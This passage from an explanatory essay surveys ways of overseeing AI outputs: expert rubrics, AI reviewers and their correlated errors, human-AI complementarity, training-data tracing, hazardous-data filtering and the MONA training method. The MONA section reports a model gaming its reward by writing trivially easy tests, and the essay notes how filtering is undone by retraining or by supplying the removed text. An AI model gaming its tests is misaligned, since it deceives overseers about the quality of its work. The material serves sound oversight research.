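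Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in the HealthBench test, or about ten per conversation. Most tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, have 15 to 40 criteria. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) drew the tasks in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, from the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations. The survey describes cost as the fundamental limit of criteria written by experts. Having models apply the criteria is one way to save money, and *ProfBench* (2025) measured how well more than 40 models do this with rubrics written by chemists, physicists, consultants and financiers.

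Even with all this recruitment, the tests leave most work uncovered. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests of AI agents with an official list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A task counts as covered if at least five test questions correspond to it. The tests cover 924 tasks, about 5 per cent, and only 208 occupations have any covered task. They cover lawyers' work heavily, but the work of legal secretaries or court clerks hardly at all.

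Mercor sells expert data, so it benefits from finding gaps. It also calls the results provisional because it left out many tests, including those that leading models already pass. But for niche tactics, the map may overstate coverage. Five questions about repairing clocks would count as coverage even if none involved a seized part.

When developers know which field a danger belongs to, they can hire from that field. For example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview for biological risk by having experts probe it and by running a trial of how much it helps people with virology protocols. Developers can't do this for a tactic nobody on the team has heard of, because they don't know which specialist to hire.

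A developer could instead wait for the output and send it to the right specialist. This might work for the clock tactic, since three words of jargon identify the trade. It works less well when the danger belongs to a different field from the question. A program that loads uploaded settings would probably go to a web developer, but only a security specialist may see what is wrong with it. Specialists therefore improve both anticipation and recognition, but only in fields where someone thought to consult them.

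### AI reviewers

A language model is trained on text from nearly every specialty. If a reviewing model was trained on text similar to that used for the model it reviews, its forecast is close to *p*, so niche tactics carry much less surprise for it than for an outsider. For a reviewer whose forecast matched the corpus, the clock tactic would carry 1.7 bits of surprise instead of 19.9.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict one another's text. Models from four openly available families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Answers from the judge's own family had an average surprisal of about 1 bit per token, and answers from other families about 2 bits. No judge rated its own text. These figures concern wording, not choices of action, but they suggest that a closely related reviewer is a much better forecaster.

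Overseers can also anticipate a model's outputs by running it on likely questions and reading the results. If a model suggests the clock tactic in three runs out of ten on average, ten runs have a 97 per cent chance of showing it at least once. But this only works if someone thinks to ask about clocks. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs on average, overseers need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

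A reviewer's lack of surprise is no sign that an output is safe. If an insecure command is common in public code, the reviewer will be as used to seeing it as the model that wrote it. Developers therefore have to ask the reviewer directly about harm. Asking directly was enough for coding agents to find most of the flaws in their own code.

Familiarity may also bias the reviewer's judgement. Awuni and colleagues found that judges supported answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges supported the same answers. Controlling for how predictable each judge found the text reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, and the judges were erratic, choosing a different winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers changed. But *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) similarly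 found that models gave higher ratings than human evaluators did to text the models found predictable, whether or not the models had written it.

AI reviewers can also share the mistakes of the model they review. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a subject that few overseers outside Colombia would know. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

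### Combining people and AI

People and models make different mistakes, so combining their judgements could work better than relying on either alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, and individual people recruited online judged 75.1 per cent correctly.

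The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent. Letting people decide those sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Giving people the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised the combined accuracy further, to 91.3 per cent. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse than unaided people where it was wrong. In a later round, after the raters had improved at the task, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help.

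This method sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about. If an AI reviewer is confident that an insecure program is safe, nobody else will look at it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to the work of overseers, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The majority answer of three unaided people was 62.5 per cent accurate, close to the 65.3 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. But on 12.7 per cent of all items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent.

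The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help, depending on whether the AI that helped them had answered correctly by itself.

| Help | Accuracy overall | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
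|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Of the cases Sonnet got wrong, people got about 500 right without its help and about 280 with it. They identified 89.7 per cent of the unsafe detailed plans without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's help.

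Shi and colleagues tested software that chose between the human and the AI answer in 260 set-ups. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the average result was 0.3 points worse than relying on the better of the two sources.

These comparisons did not come from a randomised experiment, the raters weren't specialists, and the researchers chose tasks that models find hard. But the physicians described earlier were also easily misled when a model's wrong advice cited a source. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. A person was therefore a more independent check than a second model, which is another reason to keep some people working independently.

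AI reviewers can therefore help with anticipation and often with recognition, but people who see an AI's opinion first may stop noticing errors that only they would have caught.

### Tracing outputs to the training text

Overseers might judge an unfamiliar output better if they could see where similar text appears in the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public and amounts to 4.6 trillion tokens. After a model answers, the software works as follows:

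1. It finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, and the software ignores any that lie within a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
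3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer, giving more weight to distinctive words.

To make this fast, the developers took the text that begins at each position in the corpus and sorted all these texts in dictionary order in advance. To find the longest match that begins at a certain word of the answer, the software finds where the answer from that word onwards would belong in the list. The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be directly before or after that place. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a place among 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons. On average, the main steps took 4.46 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens.

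When an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story, for example, the tool found its sentence "I'm going on an adventure" in fan fiction about hobbits. Someone who thought the model had invented the line would have learned that it had not.

Tracing starts from an output, so it doesn't help overseers anticipate anything, but it can help with recognition by showing them which specialist to ask. If a model describes the clock tactic in restorers' usual words, the search may lead to a restorers' forum, where the overseer can learn that the method is well established and perhaps what can go wrong with it.

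But OLMoTrace finds only identical wording, so the lack of a match doesn't show that an idea is new. No such search could have connected the "resonance graph" in the reworded research proposal with its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows a similar problem with programs. Renaming the variables breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. After this change, OLMoTrace ranked the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens much lower than a competing method did, although it did better with passages of seven tokens.

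A match doesn't prove that the model learned from that document either, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. In another of their examples, the model solved a competition problem correctly and the tool found a line of its arithmetic in the training data, but the model may have worked out that line itself.

A match also doesn't show whether an output is safe. Public code probably contains many examples of both secure and insecure ways to load a settings file, so the tool could find sources for either. An overseer might even be reassured to see that many programmers had used the insecure one.

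### Removing hazardous documents before training

Developers can also bring the corpus closer to what overseers know by removing specialist documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would keep a model from learning dangerous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

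The researchers built the filter by having a language model list technical terms from 24,453 biology documents related to possible misuse. Software kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the main corpus. The strictest filter removed all the others. A milder version did the same except in the last stage of training, when a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, checked the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

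The researchers tested the models with biology questions from WMDP, which cover fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original four-option test, they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second version, the models had to assess each possible answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

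The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount, but that collecting suitable text may be a serious obstacle for an attacker.

Filtering makes the output less likely, but it doesn't help overseers anticipate or recognise it, because they know no more than before. Suppose a developer removed 99 per cent of the documents that use the clock tactic. If the model matched the filtered corpus, the tactic's probability in a conversation about clocks would fall from 0.3 to about 0.004, and the outsider's KL divergence would fall from 5.1 bits to about 0.05.

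This protection weakens if somebody gives the model the missing material. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models performed well. An agent with a search tool could find such a passage itself. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic, made it harder for models to use the passage. However, no combination of safeguards withstood both a passage and retraining. The researchers note that a company that keeps control of its model could take advantage of this by storing the removed documents in a database that only trusted users can access.

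Someone also has to identify a hazard before a filter can remove it. Experts could supply examples of worrying biology, but nobody can supply examples of a tactic they have never heard of. Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text too, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Insecure coding is probably more like a general tendency, since flawed code is spread throughout public projects and much of it is unlabelled. Filtering could also make a model a worse reviewer, because a model trained without any text about a danger is less likely to recognise it.

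### Permitting only what overseers foresee

A stricter approach is to let a system do only what its overseers already expect to be good. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, an early step earns credit if the results turn out well, even if nobody understands why. With MONA, each step earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and what actually happens later has no effect. The agent therefore gets no credit for later benefits that the overseer can't foresee.

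In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them, but not on how thorough the tests were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivially easy tests. Its score rose, but its programs did poorly on thorough tests that it hadn't written. The model trained with MONA scored lower but wrote much better programs.

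The overseer's estimates must not depend on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a spectrum from approval based purely on the overseer's predictions to approval based on outcomes, where the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with MONA will also fail to learn very good strategies that people can't understand. Their example is Move 37, because no human overseer could have predicted its value. They argue that it turned out well because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be flawed, a baffling action with a high score could be a discovery or a scoring mistake, and people can't always tell which. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because the dangers from those systems were limited. That judgement seems less sound after the break-ins during security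 tests in 2026.

A rule against everything unforeseen would also have blocked the thread trick, the airline upgrade and the proof for Problem 1196. Suppose one unforeseen action in 1,000 is harmful and the others are useful. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 999 times as large as the typical benefit. It could easily be that large when an agent can delete a hospital's records, but not when a chatbot suggests ways to open a jar. Requiring foresight therefore makes more sense for actions people can't undo. Mathematicians hardly need it for a proof, because a computer can check each step before anyone relies on the result.

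The rule would also let some harmful outputs through. The overseer who expected "working login code" foresaw the insecure program in the sense that it fits that description.

Better-informed overseers would block fewer useful actions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could draw on prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as it doesn't depend on the outcome of the agent's own actions. The agent could also explain each step before anyone rates it. An explanation might persuade overseers to approve a good idea they hadn't thought of, but the researchers warn that it can also make a bad step more likely to earn a high rating.
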